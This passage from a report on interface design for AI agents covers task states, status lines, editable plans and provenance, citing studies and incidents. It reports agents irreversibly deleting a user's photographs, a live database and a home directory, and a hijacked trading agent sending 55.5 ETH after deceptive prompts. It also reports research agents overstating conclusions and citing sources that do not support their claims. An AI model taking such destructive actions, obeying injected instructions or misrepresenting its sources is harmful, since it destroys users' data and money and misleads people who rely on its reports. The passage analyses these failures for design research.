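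The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a task in version 1.0 of the protocol as a state machine with nine states, and says the client's job depends on the current state. The meanings below follow Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, and the protocol's own documents. The last column adds what each state implies for a user.

| State | Meaning | Kind | What the user may have to do |
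|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | Under way | Nothing |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Under way | Nothing |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Interrupted | Answer a question |
| Auth required | The agent needs further credentials | Interrupted | Sign in or grant access |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | Terminal | Check the result |
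| Failed | The task ended with an error | Terminal | Find out how far it got |
| Canceled | The task ended early, on cancellation | Terminal | Find out how far it got |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to do the task | Terminal | Change the request or go elsewhere |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Neither | Check again |

According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an agent works on a task until it reaches either an interrupted state, in which it needs something from outside, or a terminal state, in which the task is over. Each status can carry a message and a timestamp. Under the project's 2025 specification, an agent that needs a login for another service should move to "auth required" and describe what it needs in the message.

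According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a client can request the latest state, subscribe to a stream of updates, or, if the agent supports it, have notifications sent when nobody is connected. If a user closes her laptop at noon and opens it at three, her client can request the state again and receive "input required", even though she missed the stream.

These states cover only the first of the three parts of current state. They do not show the action under way or how much of the task remains, so a designer who wants to show either must use the free-text message or other data. The list also has no state for "blocked". If a website keeps refusing an agent's requests, the agent may stay in "working" until it gives up and moves to "failed".

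### Distinctions for users and distinctions for developers

An interface should distinguish between two states if the difference changes what the user should do or expect. The most important distinction is between interrupted and terminal states, because an interrupted agent may make no further progress until the user acts. Software can easily miss this distinction. Corti, a company that sells AI tools for healthcare, documents an A2A service whose stream of updates closes both when a run ends and when the agent needs input. A screen that showed "done" whenever the updates stopped would be wrong when the agent was waiting for input.

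Corti also reports "auth required" and "rejected" as "failed" on one of its interfaces, with a message that gives the details. If the screen shows only the state, a user whose agent needs a password will think the run is over. Even when an agent reports its state correctly, the user can see the wrong one because a program between them merged two states.

The user also needs to know how a run ended. An agent that rejects a task at the outset changes nothing, but one that fails halfway may leave 60 files in a new folder and 340 in the old one. Many runs partly succeed, as when an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't find a car. A2A requires such a run to be labeled either "completed" or "failed", and neither label is much use unless the interface also shows the result of each booking.

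Other distinctions matter only to developers. Corti's service, for example, sends an answer in fragments and marks the last fragment of each piece of output. One run may produce several pieces, such as intermediate reasoning followed by the final answer, so developers need to distinguish the end of a piece from the end of the run. The interface doesn't have to explain this to users, but it should show "finished" only when the run ends.

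It is harder to decide how much detail to include in descriptions of actions. Participants in the study by Liang and colleagues expected end users to want less detail than they wanted themselves while developing the agent. One participant set the display to show only action names, then asked for menu items with oat milk. The agent opened the menu's categories one after another, but the participant could not tell from the action names what its strategy was or whether it was working properly. An ordinary customer would have had the same difficulty. No end users tried these designs, so the participants were only guessing what end users would want.

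### Wording a status line

In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco objects to the spinner, the looping animation that designers have used for thirty years to cover delays. People learned to read it as a sign that data was on its way. But when an agent pauses for twenty seconds, they can't tell from a spinner whether it is working on a difficult step or has crashed.

Yocco suggests building a status line from an action word, a specific item and any limits on the action. His weak example is "Searching for flights…" and his better one is "Scanning the prices on Lufthansa and United to find anything under $600". If a traveller had set a limit of $400, the better line would let her catch the error before the agent booked anything, and the weak one would not. Yocco expects specific lines to build trust, but they may be more useful for helping people notice when they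 shouldn't trust the agent.

Stating an action's purpose can expose a different kind of error. Suppose the agent tidying the downloads folder reaches two copies of a thesis that its user keeps deliberately. The status "Deleting files" gives her no reason to worry. If it instead reads "Deleting the older copy of thesis.docx to remove duplicates", the words "to remove duplicates" show her that the agent has mistaken her backup for clutter. Yocco reports no experiment on his formula, so the case for it rests on examples like these.

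To show where the agent is in the task, he recommends a checklist that marks each step as complete, in progress or pending. If a currency conversion takes ten seconds longer than usual, the user can see which step is slow. Because the checklist is also a plan, it changes when the plan changes. When an agent has completed 6 of 8 steps, a progress bar based on steps shows 75 per cent. If a clash of file names then adds ten steps, the agent has completed 6 of 18 and the bar falls to 33 per cent. A count with a fixed total, such as 212 of 400 files, avoids this problem, but an open-ended literature search has no such total.

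### Fifteen years of photographs

In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop computers, to organise his wife's desktop. According to his posts, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he granted it. A folder containing the photographs his wife had taken over 15 years then disappeared. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the case as an allegation and relies on a single news report.

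The agent deleted the photographs by mistake. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, it wrote that its script had force-deleted what it took to be a separate, empty folder. The command bypassed the computer's trash, iCloud (Apple's online storage) had already synced the changes, and there was no local backup. Apple's support staff directed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and tens of thousands of files loaded again.

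Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate limited visibility, because the user could not see which files the agent was removing. The quoted posts don't describe what was on the screen, so we can only infer which display would have been enough. "Organising desktop" would have been accurate but would not have helped. A more specific line written by the model might have been worse. It would presumably have read "Deleting an empty folder", since the agent had misidentified the folder as empty, and Davidov would have had less reason to intervene than if he had seen nothing. The same would apply to the later case in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, where the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Similarly, one of the coffee agents in the study by Liang and colleagues put a medium latte in the cart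 while its stated reasoning described a large one.

The surrounding software could write a better line, such as "Deleting a folder of 40,000 photographs, bypassing the trash", by inspecting the folder before running the command. That line would at least be true whatever the model had assumed. But Davidov would have had to be looking at the right moment. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. If a user glances at the screen every ten minutes, and the deletion is equally likely to start at any point between glances, her chance of seeing a nine-second message is 9/600, or 1.5 per cent. Even then, the first files would probably be gone before she saw it.

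A live display alone would therefore not have saved the photographs. The software would have had to pause before the deletion, change the run's status from "working" to "waiting for you", and wait for Davidov to answer. Its question would also have had to name the folder and its contents, since he had just approved a deletion that sounded harmless. Pausing before every action would leave an unattended agent idle for hours, so it makes sense mainly for actions the user can't undo.

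A status that stays on the screen at least lets users see what the agent did while they were away. Davidov learned of the deletion quickly because the agent reported it. Someone who came back to just the word "Finished" might not have discovered the loss until the 30 days had passed. With "Finished; deleted one folder of 40,000 photographs", they would have known to look for a remedy in time. Yocco makes a related point about insurance underwriters, who start a quote, switch to their email and come back for the result. If the explanation vanishes along with the progress display, they can't use it when the price looks wrong.

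### Stuck but active, finished but still running

A frozen agent, such as Operator when its browser failed, takes no new actions, but an agent can also be stuck while it keeps acting. Liang and colleagues describe a hypothetical coffee agent that tries three times to add a cappuccino to the cart and fails because the button it needs is outside the visible part of the page. The agent is acting each time, so a "working" status is accurate but doesn't show that the agent is stuck. A timestamp doesn't show this either if each attempt updates it.

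The display can separate these cases by showing the times of the last action and the last new result. In a frozen run, both are old. In a loop, the display might read "Last action 4 seconds ago; last file moved 25 minutes ago". This doesn't prove that the agent is stuck, because a long calculation may produce nothing for 25 minutes and then succeed. Software can't reliably tell the two apart, so showing the times is safer than labeling the agent as stuck. The designer also has to decide what counts as a result, which is easy when the agent is moving files but difficult when it is doing research.

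If something outside the agent is blocking it, the status should identify the obstacle. Yocco contrasts "I could not check your calendar" with a message that the connection to Google Calendar is not responding and that the agent will retry in 30 seconds. A message like the second might have saved effort for the participants who kept rewriting their prompts while a website was blocking Operator. However, the software has to identify the cause first, and a website that blocks an agent doesn't always give a reason.

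The opposite error is to show "finished" too soon. Suppose an agent starts a program that copies 60 gigabytes to another drive, and the model writes its closing message while the copying continues. The surrounding software may mark the run as finished because the model has finished. A user who then unplugs the drive can lose files. Under A2A, "completed" is a terminal state, so a client can no longer subscribe to the task's updates. According to Corti's documentation, nobody can cancel or resume a task in such a state either. The copying would therefore continue with no status or stop button.

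Documented cases of exactly this kind are hard to find. In the closest one that Wang and colleagues report, an attacker gained access to a trading agent's dashboard and prompted the agent to move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

To avoid showing "Finished" too early, the software can check for programs that the agent started and keep the run open until they end, or show "Finished; one copy still running" with a way to stop it. This works for programs on the user's own computer, but not for deletions that the agent has handed to an online storage service, unless the service reports its progress. Without such a report, the screen can accurately show only that the agent has sent the request and that the outcome is unknown.

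## Plan: what the agent intends to do next

A plan shows the user the steps an agent intends to take, while the goal is the result the user wants. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might plan to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. Because they share the same goal, the user can see that their approaches differ only by reading the plan.

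A plan is written for the user and is also separate from the model's private reasoning, which is the text a model may generate before it answers. This reasoning can include options the model later drops, and the user may see a summary of it or nothing at all.

A plan also does not bind the agent. If the software only displays the plan, the model can depart from it at any point. Software can partly hold the agent to the plan by giving it one step at a time, but a step such as "Find a hotel" leaves most of the choices open.

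### Three uses of a plan

Reading a plan lets a user catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco calls a plan shown for this purpose an "intent preview". In his example, an airline has cancelled a flight and the agent proposes four steps: cancel the old booking and process the refund, book a seat on a 2:30 flight, tell the hotel that the traveller will be late, and email the new itinerary to her and her assistant. She can accept the plan, edit it or handle the matter herself. She might notice that her assistant is on leave, or that she would rather book the new seat before cancelling the old booking.

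There is a good case for letting an agent read first, then show its plan, and only then change anything. An agent that hasn't listed the downloads folder can only write "Delete the duplicates", and a user with two copies of her thesis there has to realise that this includes them. After listing the folder, the agent could write "Delete 14 duplicates, including thesis.docx". Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, partly supports this approach because it can search the web before proposing a plan.

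A plan also helps the user predict the agent's next step if the display marks the current step and the steps are small enough. Magentic-UI's plans were often coarse. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps, such as finding the latest papers on a topic and then putting their details in a spreadsheet. A user can tell from a plan like this roughly what the agent will do, but not which site it will open next or how many papers it will read.

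Users can notice when an agent deviates from its plan, provided the plan is specific enough. People who tried Magentic-UI saw it take Monday's prices when the instructions called for a weekend, and look for hotels in a blog post instead of on a booking site. A user could spot the first error by checking it against a step like "Compare weekend prices". But a step like "Find hotels" wouldn't expose the second, because it doesn't specify where to look. More specific steps would help, but they also make a plan longer, and five of the 12 participants already found the plans wordy or thought that single steps contained too much.

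### Magentic-UI: agreeing on a plan before the start

In Magentic-UI, a coordinating agent called the Orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can rewrite the steps in an editor or ask for changes in the chat, as many times as she likes, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. During the run, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

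The steps are in ordinary language so that people can read and edit them. Mozannar and colleagues note that a plan written as a computer program would be more flexible but harder to understand. They expected joint planning to expose ambiguous requests, let users add what they know, draw on users' planning skills where these exceed the agent's, and let users watch the run less closely afterwards.

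The first test of Magentic-UI used simulated users, played by a language model, on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require browsing, reading files and running code. Magentic-UI completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks alone and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task. This is weak evidence for plan review in particular, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of the tasks.

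Mozannar and colleagues then recruited 12 people with some experience using agents for one-hour sessions. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, saving a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Seven edited plans before a run started, usually to add their preferences, and ten made changes during a run, with varying success. Four said the agent followed plans faithfully, but three others were disappointed that it had not adopted their changes. One of them said "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

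If an agent ignores a user's edit to its plan, she can end up more disoriented than if she had no editor. She has corrected and accepted the plan, so she reasonably thinks she knows what will happen. The study is too small to show how often this occurs, but the interface could reduce the risk by showing the revised plan after each edit and marking where the agent incorporated the change.

### Cocoa: a plan that divides the work

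*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside a document editor for scientists. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, chooses one of several proposed plans and edits its steps like any bulleted list. She can assign each step to the agent or to herself. She can also run the steps one at a time and correct a result, for example by removing an irrelevant paper, before the next step uses it. If she rewrites a step so that later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them. For example, a step that searches for similar papers has no papers to start from if the step before it now produces a list of authors.

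Assigning a step to the user helps keep her oriented because she knows in advance where the agent will pause and what she will have to do. A plan that showed this might have helped the woman who mistook Operator's "Take Over" button for a request to make the slides herself.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same underlying agent. In a 90-minute session, sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with each system. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, and nobody rated the chat higher. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited about a third of the steps they completed (28 of 86).

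The comparison can't show whether the plan made the difference. The chat displayed no plan in advance, but it also lacked Cocoa's tools for correcting intermediate results, and either difference could explain the ratings. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test versions of Cocoa with parts removed. They also asked whether people could steer the agent, which is related to but different from knowing what it will do next.

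Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. In the laboratory, most had given every step to the agent, some because they were curious how it would do. Over the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and working out their main arguments. A few preferred to brainstorm without a full plan because they could not choose the next step until they had seen the last result. For such work, a long plan would give a false impression of how much the agent or the user knows in advance.

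### Plover: keeping a proposal apart from the plan

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, and deals mainly with plans that change during a run. One component writes the plan and another carries it out with mouse and keyboard actions. A status bar shows the status of the run and, separately, whether the plan is a draft, a proposal or locked. When the user corrects the agent, the revised plan appears beside the current one with a summary of the differences, and takes effect only after the user approves it. A branching diagram keeps the approved versions and labels each with the reason for the change.

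Plover also proposes changes itself when a run seems stuck. It intervenes only if actions repeat while recent screenshots stay much the same. It then stops the step, marks it as failed and proposes another way forward with a short reason.

Venkatesan and colleagues write the plan at time *t* as

*P*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *U*ₜ)

where *C* is the list of completed steps and *U* the list of steps still to do. A revision may change *U*, but it has to satisfy *C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ. If the agent has finished five steps of eight, a new plan can replace steps six to eight and must leave the first five as they were. Users can therefore see what was already behind them when the plan changed. The rule doesn't ensure that the agent did those five steps properly. Plover also does not yet add the user's own manual work to the plan, so if she books a room herself during a run, the plan may still list the booking as something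 to do.

Six people tried an early prototype while thinking aloud, and several had trouble with plan revisions. One mistook the proposed plan for a list of additions to the current one. Another found some of the difference labels inaccurate and struggled to compare plans whose steps were numbered differently. A third could not tell the difference between "Added" and "Changed". Venkatesan and colleagues redesigned the interface in response, but their evaluation of the finished system did not test whether the new version was clearer.

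The Plover study tested whether a person could repair an agent's failed runs. It used 38 browser and office-software tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Plover's agent, working alone, fell short on 26 of them. The first author then retried those 26, giving instructions, marking up screenshots and editing plans. With an average of about two interventions per task, 17 succeeded completely and 6 partly.

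Venkatesan and colleagues call this an upper limit because someone who built the system knows better than most users how to correct it. Chance may also account for some of the improvement. The other 12 tasks had succeeded without help despite the earlier failures, so some of the 26 might also have gone better on a second unaided attempt.

### Why a plausible plan persuades

Users usually review a plan step by step, but the fault may lie in the order of the steps or in something missing. Venkatesan and colleagues had Plover plan 25 tasks and compared the plans with recorded routes through the same software. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plans scored 0.97 for containing steps the agent could carry out, 0.62 for covering the phases of the recorded route, and 0.41 for putting those phases in the same order. The routes came from automated exploration, so a plan could differ from one and still be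 good, but the scores show that a plan can consist almost entirely of workable steps and still be a poor match for the task.

Assumptions that a plan leaves out are particularly hard to notice. In one participant's run of the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the user did not live in Washington State, which can affect the price. A plan to look up the prices of annual passes and day tickets, multiply the day-ticket price by four visits and subtract would seem complete to anyone who didn't already know about the residents' price. People often delegate a task because they don't know how to do it, which also makes it hard for them to judge a plan for it. Another participant reported being "quite lenient on the plans" because they lacked an exact mental model of the system.

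In *Plan-Then-Execute*, a larger study with 248 participants, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) examined how users' involvement in planning and execution affected their trust in agents and the results. The agents wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment, on six everyday tasks of varying risk, including booking flights and paying by credit card. They could work well given a high-quality plan and the necessary user involvement during execution. But taking part in planning was not enough to produce well-placed trust, because users could "easily mistrust" agents whose plans seemed plausible, by which He and colleagues apparently mean that users trusted them when they shouldn't have.

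This is evidence against the idea that users can safely watch the run less closely once they have agreed on a plan. Looking away does little harm if the plan is good, but if it only looks good, the run is their next chance to notice its flaws, and their confidence in the plan makes them less likely to check. According to Feng and colleagues' summary of the same study, involvement during execution improved performance but placed a high mental load on users.

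The usual measures of success can miss users who approve plans without reading them. Yocco suggests that designers aim for users to accept more than 85 per cent of plans without editing them, but a product whose users clicked "Proceed" without reading would score 100 per cent. He also suggests hiding the plan and asking test participants ten seconds later to list its steps, which would at least show whether they had read it. A stricter test would be to plant a mistake in the plan and count how many people found it. Venkatesan and colleagues also worry that seeing a plan may make people too ready to accept it, and they suggest highlighting fragile steps and uncertain decisions. That could draw a reader's attention to the residents' price, but only if the software detects that the agent is guessing.

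### A plan that changes at step six

Suppose a user approves an eight-step plan for a conference trip and goes to lunch. The first five steps go well, but at step six the agent finds that the hotel at the venue is full and revises the rest of the plan.

| Step | Plan the user approved | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reserve a refundable room at the venue | Reserve a non-refundable room across town |
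| 7 | Register for the conference | Book taxis to and from the venue |
| 8 | Email the itinerary to the user's manager | Register for the conference |
| 9 | | Email the itinerary to the user's manager |

If the agent continues without telling the user, she comes back from lunch believing that she has a refundable room at the venue. A progress list that shows only the new plan, with every step ticked, would not show her that the booking had changed. Continuing silently is reasonable only when the change stays within what she approved. If step six had read "Reserve a refundable room within walking distance", the agent could have chosen the hotel next door without asking her. The wording of a plan determines how much the agent can change without departing from it, and a vague plan allows almost any change.

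The agent could instead show the difference and carry on. How clear this is depends on how the software compares the two plans. A comparison by step number shows three changed steps and one new one, while a comparison by content shows one changed step (the room) and one new one (the taxis). The second is easier to check. The display should also keep the old step visible, perhaps crossed out, so that the user can see what she originally approved. Cocoa removed outdated steps, and some participants wanted them back because the results were still useful. Three people who tried Magentic-UI asked for plan changes to be more visible. But a user who is at lunch won't see the change until the agent has paid for the room.

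If the agent asks again, it avoids the unwanted booking but has to wait until she returns. Magentic-UI asks about every new plan, which could mean many questions. It replanned in 52.9 per cent of tasks when running on its own on WebGames, a set of 53 difficult browser puzzles. Three of the 12 participants found it excessive to approve a change they had just requested. Feng and colleagues warn that users may rubber-stamp an agent's requests if it asks for approval whenever it generates a new step.

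The choice should therefore depend on what the change would do. Yocco considers a preview essential before an agent does anything irreversible or hard to undo, spends any amount of money, or shares information with others. By that standard, the agent should ask about the room and the taxis, preferably in one question, since two Magentic-UI participants wanted questions to be combined. It can move registration from step seven to step eight without asking. If the venue's hotel had been available but the agent had planned to compare two more booking sites first, showing the difference would have been enough.

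### Instructions waiting in a queue

The plan on the screen can also differ from the actions waiting to run. An agent may tick off the last step of its plan on Friday with an email still scheduled for Monday, leaving the user to think nothing more will happen. Users need a list of pending actions as well as a plan.

The case of the hijacked trading agent, where nobody saw the queued instructions in time, shows what can happen when users don't have a visible plan. Wang and colleagues put the loss at 55.5 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and report that the attacker used deceptive prompts.

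Most of the displays described so far would not have helped the owner much. A status of "working" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the transfer. A plan based on the owner's last request would have listed the requested trades but not the transfer. A record of completed actions would have shown the transfer only after the money had gone, and cryptocurrency transfers are generally irreversible. The owner needed to see something like "Pending: send 55.5 ETH to a new address; requested from the dashboard" before the transfer ran. The software would have had to take this line directly from the queue, because a model the attacker had deceived might have described the transfer as routine.

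Asking for approval on the dashboard would not have helped either, since the attacker was using it and could have approved the transfer. The warning had to reach the owner by another route, such as a message to a phone, and the transfer had to wait long enough for the owner to respond. A one-minute delay would not help an owner who is asleep. Holding large transfers to new addresses for several hours would give the owner time to cancel, but it would also delay genuine transfers, which could be costly for someone who uses an agent to trade quickly.

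## Provenance: where the agent's information and instructions came from

Provenance covers which source a claim came from, what the agent did to it and whether anyone checked it. It also covers which person, document or other agent prompted an action. The words "requested from the dashboard" would have shown the owner of the hijacked trading agent where the transfer request came from.

Users may know the answer to one of these questions but not the others. A programmer who accepts a suggestion from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, knows that it came from Copilot. But according to a class action that Wang and colleagues include among their 224 incidents of unclear provenance, she can't tell whether Copilot composed the code or reproduced it from a public project whose licence now applies to hers. In another incident, Amazon created product listings for independent shops by copying from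 their websites without their knowledge. Some listings had AI-generated pictures, or prices that didn't match the shop's own. Shoppers could see which shop was supposedly selling the goods and could reasonably assume that the shop had checked the listing, but nobody at the shop had seen it.

### A correct source and a false conclusion

Correct provenance helps users check an agent's answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Suppose an agent copies a departure time from last year's timetable, the time has since changed, and the agent links to that timetable. The traveller can open the link and notice the year. If the agent instead guesses the right time and links to a page that doesn't contain it, the provenance is wrong even though the answer is correct.

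Errors are harder to notice when an agent's sources are all sound and support part of its conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than they justify. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. One agent concluded that AI systems learning new tasks should protect their old knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way rather than freeze it, although its sources contained evidence that freezing also works.

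To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from research reports written by seven AI systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the report's cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. For every system and every set of questions, at least 22 per cent of conclusions scored 3 or more, a level that Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading. The share was 23 to 32 per cent for OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be too high, because a person who scored a sample of 73 claims gave 3 or more to only 62 per cent of those the model had flagged.

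### How a figure loses its date and its caveat

Agents miss some context because they never read it. On one set of questions, Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna opened only 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. Luna otherwise worked from extracts in the search results, typically about 585 characters long, so it never saw caveats further down the page. Supplying the full documents and instructing the models to match each claim to its evidence cut the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

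More context disappears as agents pass material to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone. In the systems it examines, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

Suppose a user organising an all-day workshop with 200 registered attendees asks an agent to order enough lunches. The agent finds a page about attendance at an arts centre.

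| Stage | Text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | In 2019, 62 per cent of people who registered for our free evening talks attended. Attendance at all-day events was much higher. | Nothing |
| Searcher's summary | In 2019, 62 per cent of people who registered for the centre's free evening talks attended. | The caveat about all-day events |
| Researcher's note | About 62 per cent of people who register for free events attend. | The date, and the fact that these were evening talks |
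| Orchestrator's report | Expect 124 of your 200 registered guests. | The percentage and its source |
| Action | Order 124 lunches | Any sign that the number is an estimate |

If 170 people come, 46 of them get no lunch. A citation in the report might not have prevented this. If the user had followed it, she would have found the 62 per cent on the page and probably been satisfied, unless she read the next sentence.

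Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's sentences with that agent's own input to find where an error began. They call a sentence a hallucination if the input doesn't fully support it, as when "free evening talks" becomes "free events". They also count sentences that rely on uncited input, drop the citation their input had, or keep only some of the citations they need. The searcher's omission in the lunch example fits none of these categories, because what remains in its summary is true. Checking only whether the source supports each sentence will miss a caveat that the agent left out.

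A test of the method covered three open-source research systems, using 20 tasks and a language model as judge. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of the extracts copied from a single page had errors, compared with 62.0 per cent of sentences in the searcher's summaries of several pages and 70.8 per cent of sentences in the researcher's notes. Many of the errors seem to start when agents combine sources, but AI-Q also gave its researcher a weaker model than its orchestrator, and the study can't separate the two causes. Some errors then passed unchanged from one agent to the next. In one case, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator both repeated it. In another system, MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited an agent's internal notes instead of a source document.

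Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each raised the share of sentences with adequate citations from 64.5 to about 70 per cent. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Using the extracts also raised the share of correct citations from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent.

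### How often citations support their claims

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested public search and research products on 303 questions, of which 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in various fields. They split each answer into statements, downloaded the sources, and had a language model judge which sources supported which statements. Let *C* be 1 when a statement cites a source and 0 when it doesn't, and let *F* be 1 when the source supports the statement and 0 when it doesn't. Summing over every pair of statement and source,

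citation accuracy = Σ(*C* × *F*) / Σ*C*

citation thoroughness = Σ(*C* × *F*) / Σ*F*

In one example, an answer contains seven citations, four of them correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57 per cent. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer correctly cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40 per cent.

Neither score counts uncited statements that no source supports. Perplexity's research product had a citation accuracy of 58.0 per cent, yet 97.5 per cent of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. For GPT-5's research mode, the unsupported share was 12.5 per cent. A model made these judgments, and its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

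Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the eleven leading commercial models they tested, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the share that supported the claim ranged from 39 to 77 per cent. A user who follows a link and only glances at the page will therefore usually see relevant material, but it may not support the claim.

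Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls that two models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. Their scoring method may also contribute, because it compares each claim with one source at a time. A sentence that correctly combines two pages and cites both could be marked unsupported by each, and such sentences are presumably more common after a long search.

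*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises further figures from *DeepResearch Bench* and *DRACO*, two sets of test tasks for research agents.

| Measurement | Systems and questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five research products, 303 questions, August 2025 | Citations whose source supports the statement | 50.3% (Gemini) to 79.1% (GPT-5) |
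| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 questions | Pairs of claim and citation in which the source supports the claim | 24.4% (OSS-120B) to 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems, 20 tasks | Sentences needing a citation whose citations support them | 7.1% (TrajectoryKit) to 58.7% (AI-Q) |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 research tasks | Citations whose page supports the claim | 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
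| DRACO | 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity | Quality of citations | 65% for the best system |

The figure for Gemini in the first row comes from the results table in *DeepTRACE*, whose discussion gives 40.3 per cent.

The results can't be used to rank the systems, because the studies used different scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues, for example, apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and score a claim as unsupported when the judge is uncertain. Both rules lower the figure. The studies do establish that a citation on the screen is not enough to show that anyone has checked the claim.

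### Links, labels and lineage

If a citation links to a whole page, the user has to find the relevant sentence. Anthropic's Citations API, a developer feature mentioned by Onweller and colleagues, instead ties each reference to an exact range of characters in the source document. An interface can use this range to open the document at the right place and highlight the passage. In the lunch example, the interface should also show the sentence after the highlighted passage, because a box containing only "62 per cent of people who registered" would hide the caveat again.

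The interface can also mark which text the agent retrieved and which it generated. UX Magazine gives the example of a travel chatbot that quoted flight prices from patterns in its training instead of looking them up. Showing a note such as "checking live fares" only beside real lookups would have given travellers a clue. Labelling the guesses would be clearer, since people seldom notice a missing note. The person looking at ChatGPT's chart of simulated leaves needed the same kind of label on the chart itself.

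Software can apply some of these labels without relying on the model. It can mark a sentence as a quotation if the exact words appear in the source, and use its log of tool calls to separate pages the agent opened from pages it saw only in search results. It can't as easily judge whether a paraphrase is fair. The label "Checked" is too vague, because a program may have tested only that the link works. With a longer label, such as "Link works; nobody has compared the claim with the page", users can see what was checked and what wasn't.

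Links and labels describe one claim at a time. To follow a figure through a whole run, the software needs a record of lineage, meaning which items the agent made from which others. The World Wide Web Consortium has a general model for such records called PROV. It uses standard relations to connect entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or programs responsible). In the lunch example, the web page is an entity, and the searcher's summarising is an activity that *used* the page. The summary *was generated by* that activity, which *was associated with* the searcher. Following these relations backwards leads from the order for 124 lunches to the page about evening talks.

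Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV to record each tool an AI agent uses and each call to a language model, including the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. They developed it with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer and each choice influences the next. If a layer comes out wrong, researchers can search backwards for the input that led to the agent's decision, or forwards for everything the decision affected. Once the workshop's organiser learned that the 62 per cent figure didn't apply, she could search forwards to find out whether the agent had also used the figure to order chairs.

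Souza and colleagues demonstrated the model on this one process, while the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. They didn't test whether the model helped people find errors. Few users would want to read the resulting graph, so the system has a chat window where they can ask about the records in ordinary language. Another language model writes the answers, so each answer needs a link to the records behind it.

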